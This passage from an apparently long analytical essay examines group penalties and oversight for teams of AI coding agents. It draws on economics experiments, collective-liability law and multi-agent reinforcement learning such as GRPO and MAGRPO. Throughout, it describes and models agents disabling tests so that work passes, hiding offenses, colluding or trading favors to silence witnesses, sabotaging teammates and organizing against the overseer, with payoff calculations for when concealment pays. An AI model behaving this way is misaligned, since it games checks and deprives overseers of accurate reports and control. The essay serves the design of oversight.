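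In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a scheme of this kind for pollution that regulators can measure in a river but cannot trace to a particular farm or factory. Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, tested a version with six polluters. If *X* is their total pollution, each of them pays

*T*(*X*) = 0.3 (*X* − 150)

Each unit of pollution does 0.3 points of damage. Each of the six polluters pays for all the damage from units above the target of 150, no matter who emitted them, so each faces the full cost of its own pollution. The regulator collects six times the damage, so this scheme also needs a budget breaker.

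If total emissions fall below the target of 150, the tax becomes a subsidy. Changing the target shifts everyone's payment by the same amount and leaves the incentive to pollute unchanged, so the regulator can set it so that a group that behaves as planned pays nothing. An overseer of a thousand agents could likewise give each agent back the 10 points it expects to lose. But the subsidy can tempt a group to cut emissions too much. In Spraggon's design, each polluter earns 13.75 points if all six choose what is best for themselves, and 50 if all six agree to emit nothing, even though cutting emissions that far costs society more than it saves. With AI agents, a subsidy for having few detected offenses would also reward agents for hiding their offenses.

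The threat of such a tax might be enough to make polluters comply. Segerson and Wu (2005) analyze a policy that lets polluters try to meet a goal voluntarily and imposes the tax only if they fail. They show that a regulator can design the policy so that, in equilibrium, polluters meet the goal at the lowest cost and never pay the tax. Whether that is the only equilibrium depends on the design of the tax and on whether the regulator can apply it retroactively.

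### Lotteries and clearing an innocent agent

Rasmusen showed that Holmstrom's impossibility result depends on agents being indifferent to risk. If they dislike risk enough, a team can deter free-riding without an outsider. The team still shares out everything it produces, but it decides the shares by lottery whenever output is low.

For example, five agents might together produce 100 points and get 20 each. If one slacks, it saves 8 points of effort and output drops to 90. Under the scapegoat scheme, one agent chosen at random gets nothing and the other four get 22.5 each. Under the massacre, one agent chosen at random gets all 90 and the other four get nothing. Each agent gets 18 points on average under either scheme. An agent that cares only about its average saves 8 points of effort by slacking and loses only 2 points of reward, so neither scheme deters it.

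A risk-averse agent values these three arrangements very differently. If it values a payment at its square root, the certain 20 is worth about 4.5 to it, the scapegoat lottery 3.8 and the massacre only 1.9. Rasmusen proved that the massacre can produce efficient effort if any scheme that shares out the whole output can, because no other lottery is as risky.

He also pointed out that the proof's main weakness is its assumption that output never falls by accident. If it sometimes did, the massacre would hurt more innocent agents than the scapegoat scheme and might lose its advantage. A further problem for AI agents is that standard policy-gradient training aims to maximize average reward, so it gives an agent no reason to dislike risk.

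Evidence that clears one agent can take the place of risk aversion. Legros and Matthews (1993), and later Rahman and Obara, studied teams that can identify an innocent member after a failure but not the culprit. Suppose the log shows that one of the five coding agents was waiting for a reply when someone disabled the test. The team can fine the other four agents 2 points each and give the 8 points to the cleared agent. The fines and the reward add up to zero, so no points are destroyed, and the culprit is still fined. The scheme works only if an agent that misbehaves cannot get itself cleared.

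An overseer that loses nothing by imposing penalties gains less from this, because it does not need to balance the payments. It can exempt the agent it has cleared, and so penalize three innocent agents after a failure instead of four. Giving that agent the fines from the other four would be unwise, because the agent would then profit from failures.

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) shows how serious this conflict of interest can be when an overseer does not know everything its agents can do. In the paper's example, two agents compete for a bonus that goes to whichever produces more. Unknown to the overseer, each can also take an action, such as sabotage, that requires no effort and guarantees that it wins if the other works normally. In the only equilibrium, both agents take this action and produce nothing, and the overseer still pays the bonus.

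Dai and Toikka conclude that an overseer should make the agents' rewards rise and fall together to guard against actions it has not thought of. The scapegoat scheme, the massacre and the transfer to a cleared agent all break this rule, because one agent gains when another loses. A uniform group penalty follows it. But the best guarantee comes from making rewards proportional to the value of the output, and a forcing contract does not do this. Proportional rewards still leave some free-riding, so even this guarantee has value only if the team is productive enough.

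### The cost of penalizing the innocent

A penalty that deters can still do more harm than good if penalizing innocent agents is harmful enough. Miceli and Segerson's *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (a 2004 working paper, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2007) models this harm. In the model, one unknown member of a group of *n* has committed an offense, and each point of a fine that falls on an innocent member does *σ* points of harm to society. The authority can fine everyone, fine a member at random, or pay for evidence that identifies the offender with probability *p*.

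For deterrence, fining everyone is never better than every alternative. A larger random fine deters just as well, as in the earlier calculation for the five coding agents, and individual punishment is better once the authority can buy evidence that is worth its price.

The result is different if the aim is to give the offender the punishment that fits the offense. Let *B*(*F*) be the social benefit of fining the offender *F* points. It rises up to the fitting fine and falls after that, so the authority cannot make up for a low chance of hitting the offender by increasing the fine. A group fine is then worth

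*B*(*F*) − (*n* − 1)*σF*

and a random fine is worth exactly 1/*n* of that. If it is worth fining one random member, it is *n* times better to fine them all.

Suppose there are five suspects, *σ* is 0.5 and *B*(*F*) = 10*F* − *F*², so the fitting fine is 5 points. The best group fine is 4 points, which is worth 16. Even ignoring the resources needed to gather evidence, an authority that identifies the offender half the time can achieve at most 11.3 by fining the most likely suspect. Individual punishment is better only if the authority identifies the offender more than about 67% of the time. But if *σ* is 2.5 or more, no group fine is worth imposing.

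An overseer of AI agents has little reason to want retribution, but the case in which group punishment wins is still relevant if penalties are capped. A cap has much the same effect as requiring a fine to fit the offense, because both stop the overseer from making up for weak evidence with a larger penalty.

How high to set *σ* is a moral choice as well as a practical one. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, contrast the English jurist William Blackstone, who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to making one innocent person suffer, with Otto von Bismarck, who reportedly held the opposite view. They argue that punishing innocent people is often a choice rather than an error, because a society with several suspects has to decide whether to punish all, some or none of them. For AI agents, the practical harm is easier to estimate than the moral harm. It is the work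 lost when the overseer suspends an innocent agent, or the good behavior that a misplaced penalty discourages in training.

### Experiments with people who could not talk

*Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997) compared a forcing contract with several alternatives. Its 408 subjects were students at New York University, most of whom worked in anonymous groups of six. In each round, a subject chose an effort *e* between 0 and 100, which cost *e*²/100 points. The group's output was the sum of the six efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, and it sold for 1.5 points per unit. Subjects saw their group's output but not one another's effort. The efficient effort was 75 per subject.

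When the six members simply shared the revenue, each earned the most by choosing an effort of 12.5. Average effort started at about 35 and fell to 19 by the twenty-fifth round, as the theory predicts.

Under the forcing contract, the subjects shared the revenue if output reached 450 and got about one point each if it did not. Everyone choosing 75 was an equilibrium, but an unattractive one. Even if all six chose 75, the group would miss the target about half the time because of the random number. Each member could expect to earn only 3.5 points per round and would lose about 55 in any round when the group missed. A single member could make the target unreachable by cutting effort by more than 40.

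The contract did badly. Groups that missed the target often enough gave up, and their output collapsed. Nalbantian and Schotter also tried an easier target of 240 and a version without the random number, and the contract still did worse than the best alternative, so noise cannot fully explain the failure. Members also had to trust one another. Groups that had spent 25 rounds free-riding under revenue sharing worked less hard under later schemes, which suggests that an overseer should announce a group penalty before free-riding becomes a habit.

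The best of the group schemes was a contest in which the team with the lower output had to pay 360 points to the other. It produced more effort than the forcing contract, and results varied less between groups. This was surprising because in Holmstrom's theory, competition is valuable only as a source of information. But the subjects could only choose a number, so they couldn't sabotage the other team. Dai and Toikka's warning and Anthropic's observation of instances sabotaging one another's code therefore still apply to AI agents.

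Checking individuals worked well when the checks were frequent. In a smaller test with 30 subjects, those who had a 70% chance of being checked typically chose the efficient effort. When the same people later had a 30% chance of being checked, their median effort fell almost to zero. Both responses fit the incentives, since slacking earned 47 points on average at the higher rate and 84 at the lower one, while working earned 56 at either.

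*Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004) compared a fine on everyone with a fine on one randomly chosen member. University students and managers of Costa Rican coffee mills played polluters in pairs. Each player could cut pollution by 0 to 3 units, and the efficient outcome was for both to cut 2. If a pair cut less than 4 units in total, the two players shared a fine under one rule, and one of them paid it all under the other. Each player played at least five rounds under one rule, then at least five under the other with a new partner.

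| Subjects | First rule: share of rounds with efficient play | Second rule: share of rounds with efficient play |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, 16 pairs | Collective fine: 25% | Random fine: 60% |
| Students, 21 pairs | Collective fine: 35% | Random fine: 47% |
| Students, 16 pairs | Random fine: 36% | Collective fine: 59% |

The order of the two fines mattered more than which fine was used. Whichever came second did better, probably because the subjects had learned how the game worked. Alpízar and colleagues concluded that the two fines were equivalent, as they should be for people indifferent to risk. Their statistical test is unreliable, because the counts for one group of students add up to 105 rounds when that group played only 80. But the round-by-round results support the same conclusion. Students who started with a collective fine played efficiently in 35% of rounds, and students who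 started with a random fine did so in 36%.

Even the better results fall well short of the theory, and the payoffs help explain why. If the partner cut 2 units, a player earned 74 points by also cutting 2 and 72 by cutting 1. If the partner cut 1 unit, the player earned 32 by cutting 2 and 47 by cutting 1. Cutting 2 was therefore worthwhile only for a player at least 88% sure that the partner would do the same. Good behavior is very fragile when a fine is just large enough to make it an equilibrium, so an overseer should set a group penalty well above that minimum.

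Taxes on total pollution, which do not depend on such trust, brought groups closer to the target. In Spraggon's experiment, six subjects would have emitted a total of 600 units without a tax, and the target was 150. He varied what they knew about one another and whether they were all the same size.

| What subjects knew | Average total, identical members | Average total, members of different sizes |
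|---|---|---|
| Everyone's payoffs | 158 | 170 |
| Their own payoffs and the size of the group | 175 | 175 |
| Only their own payoffs | 151 | 197 |

Each average comes from only three groups, so the differences between the cells are uncertain, but every total is far below 600. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, also found that such taxes brought emissions close to the social optimum when subjects could not communicate. Changing the pollution level at which the tax began did not affect average emissions, but it made individual decisions less efficient.

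A group can hit its target even if its members do not behave as they should. If large and small polluters in Spraggon's experiment all emitted 25 units, the total would be exactly 150, but the small ones would be polluting too much and the large ones cutting back too far. *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards* (Spraggon, 2002) reports an earlier experiment that tested four group schemes, some based on Holmstrom's contract and some on Segerson's tax. A well-designed scheme could bring the group to the target, but none of the four made every individual comply, and people who had made the right choice could still face heavy fines because of the others. An overseer that looks only at the total number of disabled tests could therefore conclude that its penalty is working while some agents still disable tests and the careful ones are penalized for it.

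The subjects in these experiments could not agree on a plan or put pressure on one another. Fixed group fines became more efficient when Vossler, Poe and colleagues let subjects talk (*Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, 2006).

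## Whether members police one another or cover for one another

People who can talk to one another can agree to keep a rule or to hide that they have broken it. A group penalty gives each member a stake in what its teammates do, and much of the case for such penalties depends on how members respond. If one of the five coding agents notices a teammate marking a test to be skipped, it could object, undo the edit, report it, do nothing or help conceal it.

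### Why members might enforce the rules

Teammates often see what the overseer can't. Dillbary and Miceli found only a few articles on collective liability as a policy tool, and those mostly praise it for getting members to watch one another beforehand and provide information about the culprit afterwards. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson made an influential version of this argument in 2003. The news article *Collective sanctions widely realized* quotes him as saying that people who did nothing wrong are punished because they are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals". The article also gives an objection from George Fletcher, another law professor, who accepts that a tribe may have a duty to help its government but denies that the government may therefore threaten the whole tribe.

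Levinson argues that penalizing one random member of a close-knit group gives the group the same incentives as penalizing everyone (quoted in Chapkovski, 2021, *Strike one hundred to educate one*). Members who care about one another will try to prevent a penalty on any of them.

Economists have worked out how this pressure could solve the free-rider problem. In the earlier example, a repair costs a coding agent 30 points of effort and brings it only 20, its share of the 100 points the repair adds. In 1992 Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear added peer pressure to this kind of model. If teammates refuse to help an agent that skips its repair, and this costs the agent more than 10 points, it does better to make the repair. Where effort can vary continuously, let *P*(*a*ᵢ) be the pressure on agent *i* when its effort is *a*ᵢ. With *n* agents sharing the output *x* equally, and *v*ᵢ the cost of effort,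 the agent works until

(1/*n*) · ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ − *P*′(*a*ᵢ) = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ)

Pressure falls as effort rises, so *P*′ is negative and the second term adds to the incentive. In a team of five, an agent's share provides one-fifth of the incentive it needs, and pressure must provide the rest.

Teammates have a reason to apply this pressure because each of them loses 20 points when a repair is missing. If the overseer rewarded each agent only for its own repairs, they would lose nothing and could ignore the offender. But pressure hurts the agent that receives it and may take effort from those who apply it, so a team can produce more and still be worse off.

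Teammates who expect to work together again have a simpler threat, which is to stop working themselves. Yeon-Koo Che and Seung-Weon Yoo analyzed this in 2001. Suppose two agents each have a task that succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works and 40% of the time if it slacks. An agent that works loses 1 point. To make working worthwhile, an overseer that rewards each agent for its own success must offer a bonus of 2.5 points, or 2 points per agent on average. If the agents work together only once and the overseer rewards them only when both tasks succeed, each agent's bonus must be 3.125 points, which also averages 2.

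Suppose that the agents can see each other's effort and that after every job there is a 90% chance of another one together. Each can threaten to slack on all later jobs if the other slacks once. A joint bonus of about 2.16 points is then enough to keep both working, and it pays each agent 1.38 points on average. The threat works because, under joint pay, each agent's slacking lowers the other's expected pay. It would not deter an instance that ends with its task. If the overseer instead rewarded whichever agent did better, repeated contact could help the two agree to slack together.

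Peer pressure still depends on the threat of a penalty. In Li and Schnedler's model, members find it painful to refuse a request from a colleague who is working hard, and the pain grows with how much the colleague has contributed. Any member could use this reluctance to get the others to work, but has no reason to if the manager will not blame the group.

### Before and after the offense

A group penalty can give an agent a reason to prevent a teammate's offense but also a reason not to report one that has already happened. Suppose the overseer finds 20% of disabled tests without help and 90% of those that a witness reports, and takes 10 points from each of the five agents whenever it finds one. An agent that sees a teammate disable a test and says nothing can expect to lose 2 points. It would lose nothing if it prevented the offense, but if it let the offense happen and then reported it,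 it could expect to lose 9.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of discovery without a report, *q* the chance with one and *P* the penalty. Preventing the offense lowers the witness's expected penalty by *pP*, and reporting it raises that penalty by (*q* − *p*)*P*. Doubling the penalty only doubles both figures, to 4 and 14 points. An overseer does better by finding more offenses itself. If it found 80% of them without reports, prevention would lower the witness's expected penalty by 8 points and reporting would raise it by only 1.

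The penalty can also give members a reason to cover for the culprit. A witness that reduces the chance of discovery from 20% to zero saves 2 points, the same as it would have saved by preventing the offense. Dillbary (2021), in *The Case Against Collective Liability*, warns that people who know the culprit may keep quiet, lie or plot with others to lie. One of Dillbary's examples of collective liability is a surgical team held jointly liable for a misplaced sponge. A nurse who notices the sponge during the operation has good reason to speak up, but one who remembers it a week later, when nobody else suspects anything, may have a reason to keep quiet.

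Dillbary also argues that collective liability can weaken the incentive to monitor. One way this could happen is that agents free-ride on one another's monitoring. Suppose that an agent loses 3 points by checking a teammate's edits, and that the check prevents an offense that would have lost each of the four innocent agents 2 points. The check saves those four agents 8 points in total, but the agent that does it saves only 2 and loses 3, so each would rather leave the job to another.

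The incentives are different when the overseer knows about the failure but not who caused it. A teacher who keeps the whole class in until somebody says who threw the eraser gives every witness a reason to speak, because naming the culprit spares them the rest of the penalty. A group penalty can therefore encourage witnesses to name the culprit in a known failure while discouraging them from revealing a hidden one, such as the disabled test before anyone finds it.

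A witness has no reason to stay silent if the overseer exempts it from the group penalty when it reports. The overseer can do this in two ways, which have the same effect on the witness but very different effects on its teammates.

| Whom the overseer penalizes after a report | Witness's expected loss if silent | Witness's expected loss if it reports | Expected loss to each other innocent agent after a report |
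|---|---|---|---|
| All five agents | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Everyone except the witness | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Only the culprit | 2 | 0 | 0 |

(If nobody reports, the overseer penalizes all five agents whenever it finds the disabled test.)

Exemption also makes the penalty a better deterrent. A culprit loses 2 points if the other members stay silent and 9 if one of them reports it. If disabling the test is worth 5 points to the culprit, it will disable the test only if it expects the others to stay silent.

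However, a witness exempted for reporting no longer has a reason to prefer prevention. It loses nothing either way, so if stepping in takes any effort, it will wait and report. If reporting also earns a reward, the witness is better off when the offense takes place. An exemption can also tempt a guilty agent to accuse a teammate before anyone accuses it, so a scheme for reports between AI agents has to require evidence.

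### When a group organizes against the overseer

Members may go beyond staying silent and press one another to break the rule. In papers from 1988 and 1990, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed a formal theory of when a sanctioned group enforces compliance and when it turns against the authority. In his theory, each member decides whether to obey and, separately, whether to help make others obey, help them resist, or stay out of it. A member may break the rule and still urge everyone else to keep it, because it gains from its own offense and loses from theirs.

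Whether members police one another or cover for one another depends on how much they gain or lose from a teammate's offense. With a 20% chance of discovery and a penalty of 10 points, every other agent loses 2 points on average each time an agent disables a test. If only the culprit benefits, each of the others would give up as much as 2 points to stop it. But suppose that disabling the test lets the whole project pass, and that this earns every agent 3 points. Each agent then comes out 1 point ahead when a teammate disables a test. An agent that insists on leaving the test alone deprives each teammate of that point, which gives them a reason to press it to go along.

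Doubling the penalty to 20 points raises the expected penalty to 4 points, which exceeds the gain of 3, but it also makes concealment more valuable. If the agents can cut the chance of discovery to 5%, perhaps by agreeing on a false explanation for the edit, the expected penalty falls to 1 point. Each agent is then 2 points ahead, minus whatever it lost by concealing the offense. The penalty would then have to exceed 60 points to make the offense unprofitable. A harsher group penalty thus gives members a stronger reason to organize, and they will organize against the overseer if they lose less by hiding offenses than by giving them up.

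Members of a close-knit team have a lot of influence over one another. They can use it to overcome the free-riding that discourages monitoring, but they can also use it to keep a witness quiet. The computer simulations in *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* produced groups that enforced norms against the collective good even though their members had incentives to serve it. Those conditions could reverse the usual effect of group cohesion.

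*Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* reports simulations in which the outcome depended on the combination of the incentive's size, members' influence over one another, and how far one member's reward came at another's expense. Factory workers who compete for a fixed pool of bonuses, for example, have a reason to press a fast colleague to slow down. A uniform group penalty does not create this rivalry, but a prize for the best agent might.

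### Paying for silence

The culprit can still offer a witness more for its silence than an exemption from the penalty is worth. Jean Tirole modeled such side agreements in 1986 with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. If an honest report would cost the worker money, he can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. The owner therefore has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay for her silence. AI agents may have no money to offer, but they could trade favors, such as approving one another's changes.

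In the coding example, an exempt witness gains 2 points by reporting, and the culprit loses 7. If the culprit offers the witness between 2 and 7 points to keep quiet, both are better off with the deal than with a report. To outweigh any such offer, the overseer has to add a reward of more than 5 points for reporting.

Whether members cover for the culprit depends heavily on which of the two exemptions applies. If a report leads to a penalty on everyone except the witness, the other three innocent agents also lose 7 points each, so they have a reason to help the culprit keep the witness silent. The four could together offer the witness up to 28 points, and the overseer's reward would have to exceed 26. If a report leads to a penalty on the culprit alone, the three bystanders gain 2 points each. The four innocent agents then gain 8 points in total from a report, more than the 7 the culprit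 loses, so if all five can bargain, the culprit cannot offer the others enough to stay silent and still come out ahead.

*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) analyzes a two-person version. An architect draws up a plan and a builder carries it out. The builder can tell from the plan whether the architect worked hard, but nobody can observe the builder's effort. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds and cannot pay either of them less than zero. She could ask the builder to report on the architect, and withhold the architect's pay if the report is bad. The builder's own pay does not depend on his report, so he loses nothing by being honest. But that also means he has no reason to refuse if a lazy architect offers him a bribe not to "snitch".

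Suppose an architect and a builder each have to spend 1 point of effort on an owner's project, which succeeds 80% of the time if both work and 40% of the time if only one does. With honest reports, the owner can get both to work by paying an average of 3 points in total. If neither could observe the other, she would have to pay 4. Baliga and Sjöström show that when the builder can observe the architect and the two can make side agreements, she still pays less than 4. She therefore benefits from what the builder observes, even though the two may use it against her.

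To get this benefit, the owner gives up on reports and pays only for success. She lets the two contract with each other, in many cases by hiring one of them to manage and pay the other. The builder is often the natural choice for manager because he can pay the architect according to the quality of the plan. But if the architect's effort is costly and adds little to the chance of success, the builder would be tempted to save the money, and the owner may do better to put the architect in charge.

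Reports become useful again if the owner can keep them secret. When nobody can verify whether the builder told on the architect, a promise of silence is hard to enforce. Paying secret and partly random wages also helps, because someone who has promised a bribe can claim never to have received the money to pay it. But secrecy fails if the owner can collude too, because she could persuade the builder to send a bad report on a hardworking architect and avoid paying the architect's wage.

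### What people did in experiments

A group penalty can reduce misconduct even when members cannot police one another. *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* (Schild, 2026) describes four experiments in which participants wrote down a number in private, saw a random number on a screen and earned money by saying that the two matched. Nobody could tell whether any one person was lying, but the researchers could see when a group claimed more matches than chance would produce. Collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40%. Since participants could not see one another cheat, they must have been responding to the penalty itself or to the harm it would do to others.

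An exploratory analysis suggests that concern for others played some part, because people who scored higher on emotionality responded more strongly. The full project, *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, had 11,020 participants across these experiments and two more studies of who supports such punishment. The result is good evidence about people, but an AI agent that does not care what happens to its teammates would lack one possible reason to respond.

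Chapkovski's experiment let some subjects police one another. The subjects were 108 Columbia University students in fixed groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, a subject had 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a group project. Every token contributed paid half a token to each of the three members, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. A computer checked the group with a probability of one in three. If it found a contribution of 10 tokens or less, it took 7 tokens either from that member or from all three. In half of the groups, members could then spend tokens to reduce one another's earnings, losing 1 token for every 2 they took away.

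| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Only the offender pays | All three members pay |
|---|---|---|
| Members cannot penalize one another | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Members can penalize one another | 11.35 | 10.03 |

In one experiment, groups with a collective fine whose members could also penalize one another contributed less than groups with individual fines. They should have contributed the most if group penalties encouraged policing. Most subjects also considered collective fines unfair, which Chapkovski thinks explains the lower contributions.

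The experiment is weaker evidence against group penalties than it first appears. Chapkovski's test of the difference treats every round as a separate observation, although the same few people made decisions in all 15 rounds. In a regression that accounts for this, the average effect of collective fines is −0.7 tokens, with a standard error of 1.2, so it could easily be zero. The fine was also too small to make contributing worthwhile. Contributing the required 11 tokens left a subject 5.5 tokens worse off, while the expected fine for contributing nothing was about 2.3 tokens. Because the computer already saw each member's contribution, members also had no private knowledge that a group penalty could bring out.

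In an earlier unpublished experiment that Chapkovski summarizes, Dickson (2007) put people in groups of five and gave one member the power to punish the other four collectively. When the punisher earned more if the group contributed more, punishment increased cooperation slightly and briefly. When the punisher's interests were opposed to the group's, the effect was entirely negative. Members may have little reason to enforce the wishes of an authority that profits from their losses.

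#### Committing to a penalty in advance

A group penalty worked much better when members knew about it before they acted. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023), groups of four played 50 rounds. In each round, each member either kept all 20 of its tokens or put them all into a group account. Each contribution paid 10 tokens to each of the four members. Members saw exactly how much the group had contributed, but the information about each individual's contribution was wrong 40% of the time. Their position was much like that of an overseer who knows that a team has failed but has poor evidence about who is responsible.

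The researchers compared penalties on individuals with penalties on the whole group. Some groups decided on penalties after seeing the results, while others decided beforehand and the computer applied them automatically. A collective penalty took 20 tokens from everyone, including the person who had chosen it.

| Type of penalty | Members who contributed in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
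| On individuals, decided afterwards | 29% |
| On everyone, decided afterwards | 30% |
| On individuals, decided beforehand | 50% |
| On everyone, decided beforehand | 62% to 66% |

(The last row gives a range because two of the paper's analyses imply different figures.)

Most of the benefit came from deciding on penalties beforehand. A collective penalty decided afterwards worked no better than an individual one, probably because the person who imposed it also had to pay. When members decided beforehand, a collective penalty seems to have worked better than an individual one, but the evidence for this is weak. Over all 50 rounds, groups that could commit to a collective penalty earned no more than groups with no penalties, but in the last ten rounds they earned about 40 tokens per member, against about 37 in groups with no penalties.

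Members' support for the collective penalty also seems to have mattered. All four members said whether they wanted it, and the computer followed the answer of one member chosen at random. Duell and colleagues could therefore compare equally supportive groups with and without the penalty.

| Members in favor, out of four | Contribution rate without the penalty | Contribution rate with the penalty |
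|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% |
| 2 | 43% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 92% |

With only one supporter, the rise in contributions was too small to distinguish from chance. Members also earned less with the penalty than without it (33.8 tokens against 37.8), although that difference could also be chance. With two or three supporters, contributions rose by more than 30 percentage points. A vote may work partly because members learn from it what to expect of one another. This matters because contributing is worthwhile under this penalty only if everyone else contributes too. An overseer can make a penalty automatic without a vote, but these results suggest that announcing it may not be enough if most of the team expects others to break the rule.

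#### Letting members talk

Talking can also help members learn what to expect, which may be why it made fixed fines more efficient in the pollution experiments of Vossler and colleagues. But under schemes that combined a tax with a subsidy, talking led groups to cut pollution too much.

Both results make sense if communication helps a group do whatever benefits its members most. Under a well-chosen fixed fine, the group does best by meeting the target, and talking lets members trust one another to do their part. Under a tax with a subsidy, as in Spraggon's design, members can earn more by cutting emissions further. An overseer who lets agents talk therefore has to consider what they would gain by acting together, including by hiding offenses. The pollution experiments could not show hiding because the regulator always measured total emissions correctly.

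### Removing group liability from loans

Small loans to poor borrowers provide a test outside the laboratory. Many lenders have required members of a borrowing group to repay the loan of anyone who defaults, and Chapkovski cites the Grameen Bank's program as an example. Lenders hoped that borrowers would choose reliable partners, monitor one another and press those who fell behind. If this policing was essential, defaults should have risen when a bank stopped penalizing the group.

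The economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan tested group liability in two randomized trials with a bank in the Philippines, published in 2014. In one trial, the bank removed group liability from about half of 169 lending centers, chosen at random. Default did not increase, even after three years, and the centers without group liability had more members than those that kept it. But these borrowers had originally joined under group liability, so they might already have screened out unreliable partners. The other trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning new villages to group or individual loans. Default was again no different, though the bank set up fewer groups where it offered individual loans.

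Borrowers in both trials kept meeting every week, whichever kind of loan they had, so they could still see who had paid. Wanting to keep a good name among neighbors may therefore have had much of the effect intended for the group penalty. Each borrower also still had her own loan to repay. But the penalty may have mattered to some people, because in the existing centers, borrowers with weaker social ties were more likely to have trouble repaying after the change.

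The trials suggest that an overseer can have AI agents check one another's work without penalizing them for one another's offenses, although a group penalty usually combines the two. It is less clear whether checking alone would be enough for agents, because they may not care about their reputations the way the borrowers did.

### Making prevention easier than concealment

The experiments supported group penalties that members knew about in advance and could not escape, in groups where at least half the members wanted the penalty or where members could agree on a plan. Dickson's result adds the condition that the authority's interests not conflict with the group's. But none of these laboratory experiments let a member block another's offense before it took effect, and the witness calculation most favors a group penalty when members can do that.

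An overseer of five coding agents could create that power by requiring a teammate to approve every change to the tests. The reviewer would see each edit in time to refuse it and would lose very little by refusing. If the overseer also ran hidden tests that found 80% of the faults, and the penalty were 10 points, a reviewer that let a bad edit through would lose 8 points on average. Naming one reviewer for each change would also keep the agents from leaving the checking to one another.

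The same arrangement could fail if the team gains when its project passes. Suppose a bad edit gets the project through and earns each agent 9 points. The reviewer then comes out one point ahead by approving it, and all five agents have the same reason to keep quiet. To rely on the reviewer to refuse, the overseer would have to take back those 9 points, on top of the penalty, whenever it found the fault.

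## What a uniform penalty does inside reinforcement learning

In training, a group penalty can work even on agents that do not foresee it, but whether it has any effect depends on which runs the training program compares with one another.

### When the penalty cancels out

Suppose an overseer trains the five coding agents with GRPO, gives them all the same assignment and uses the average reward of their five runs as the baseline. An agent earns 1 point if its tests pass and 0 if they fail. One agent passes by disabling a test, two pass honestly and two fail. The overseer finds the disabled test, cannot tell which agent disabled it and takes 2 points from each agent.

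| Agent | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage if all five lose 2 points | Advantage if only the culprit loses 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled a test | +0.4 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Passed honestly (two agents) | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Failed (two agents) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The group penalty changes nothing. A penalty of *P* lowers each agent's reward *r*ᵢ by *P*, but it also lowers the average reward *r̄* by *P*:

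(*r*ᵢ − *P*) − (*r̄* − *P*) = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

A penalty of 2,000 points would have no more effect than a penalty of 2. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the usual version of GRPO does, doesn't change this, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves their spread unchanged. Training still reinforces disabling the test, just as it would without the penalty.

The penalty changes the agents' advantages only if the comparison set includes runs that were not penalized. Suppose the set contains 40 runs from eight teams of five, and the overseer penalizes one team by 2 points per agent. The average reward falls by 0.25 points, so each penalized agent's advantage falls by 1.75 and every other agent's rises by 0.25.

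### Comparing whole teams

An overseer can get the same effect by treating a whole team's work as one run. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with MAGRPO, a version of GRPO for teams. The team attempts the same task several times and gets one joint reward for each attempt. MAGRPO calculates one advantage for each attempt and uses it to update every agent. In the earlier example of eight team runs, all five agents in the run with the disabled test would receive its advantage of −1.75, including the four that made proper repairs.

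Any system that trains agents on a shared team reward already uses a group penalty, even if the overseer doesn't think of it as one. Whenever a team does worse than average, training makes every member's actions less likely.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers trained such teams as of May 2026. Besides MAGRPO, it lists MAPoRL, Dr. MAS and CoLLM-MAAC as systems that give all agents one team reward. Of the 84 papers and systems it covers, ten use only a shared reward and 15 combine several kinds of reward.

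A shared reward can work well in a small team. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to write a short and a long summary of the same text, with a joint reward for suitable lengths, a consistent style and the use of linking words. The trained pair scored 94.5 out of 100, while agents that worked in parallel without this training scored 23.2. Larger teams or longer tasks may be harder. According to Zhang's survey, Dr. MAS found that GRPO became unstable when applied unchanged to several agents, and that normalizing each agent's advantages separately restored stability.

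Less is known about commercial systems. Moonshot AI has disclosed that it trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, the agent that assigns work, to direct up to 100 sub-agents. The orchestrator's reward combines the task result with bonuses for working in parallel and for sub-agents that finish their jobs. Moonshot reduces both bonuses to zero during training. It is unclear from the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code whether those companies train their agents to work as teams, or with what rewards.

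A team reward does not always train every agent on the team. The research system Puppeteer trains only its orchestrator and keeps the sub-agents' weights fixed. If a sub-agent disabled a test, a penalty could teach the orchestrator to choose that sub-agent less often, but it would not change the sub-agent.

### Noise from the other agents

When an overseer compares whole teams, an innocent agent's actions become less likely after a teammate's offense. Suppose the coder can write a function in two equally good ways and happened to choose the first in the run where the tester disabled a test. Training then makes the coder slightly less likely to choose the first way again. In other runs, the tester's offense will coincide with the second way, so these effects cancel over many runs. Until then, they obscure what the coder should be learning.

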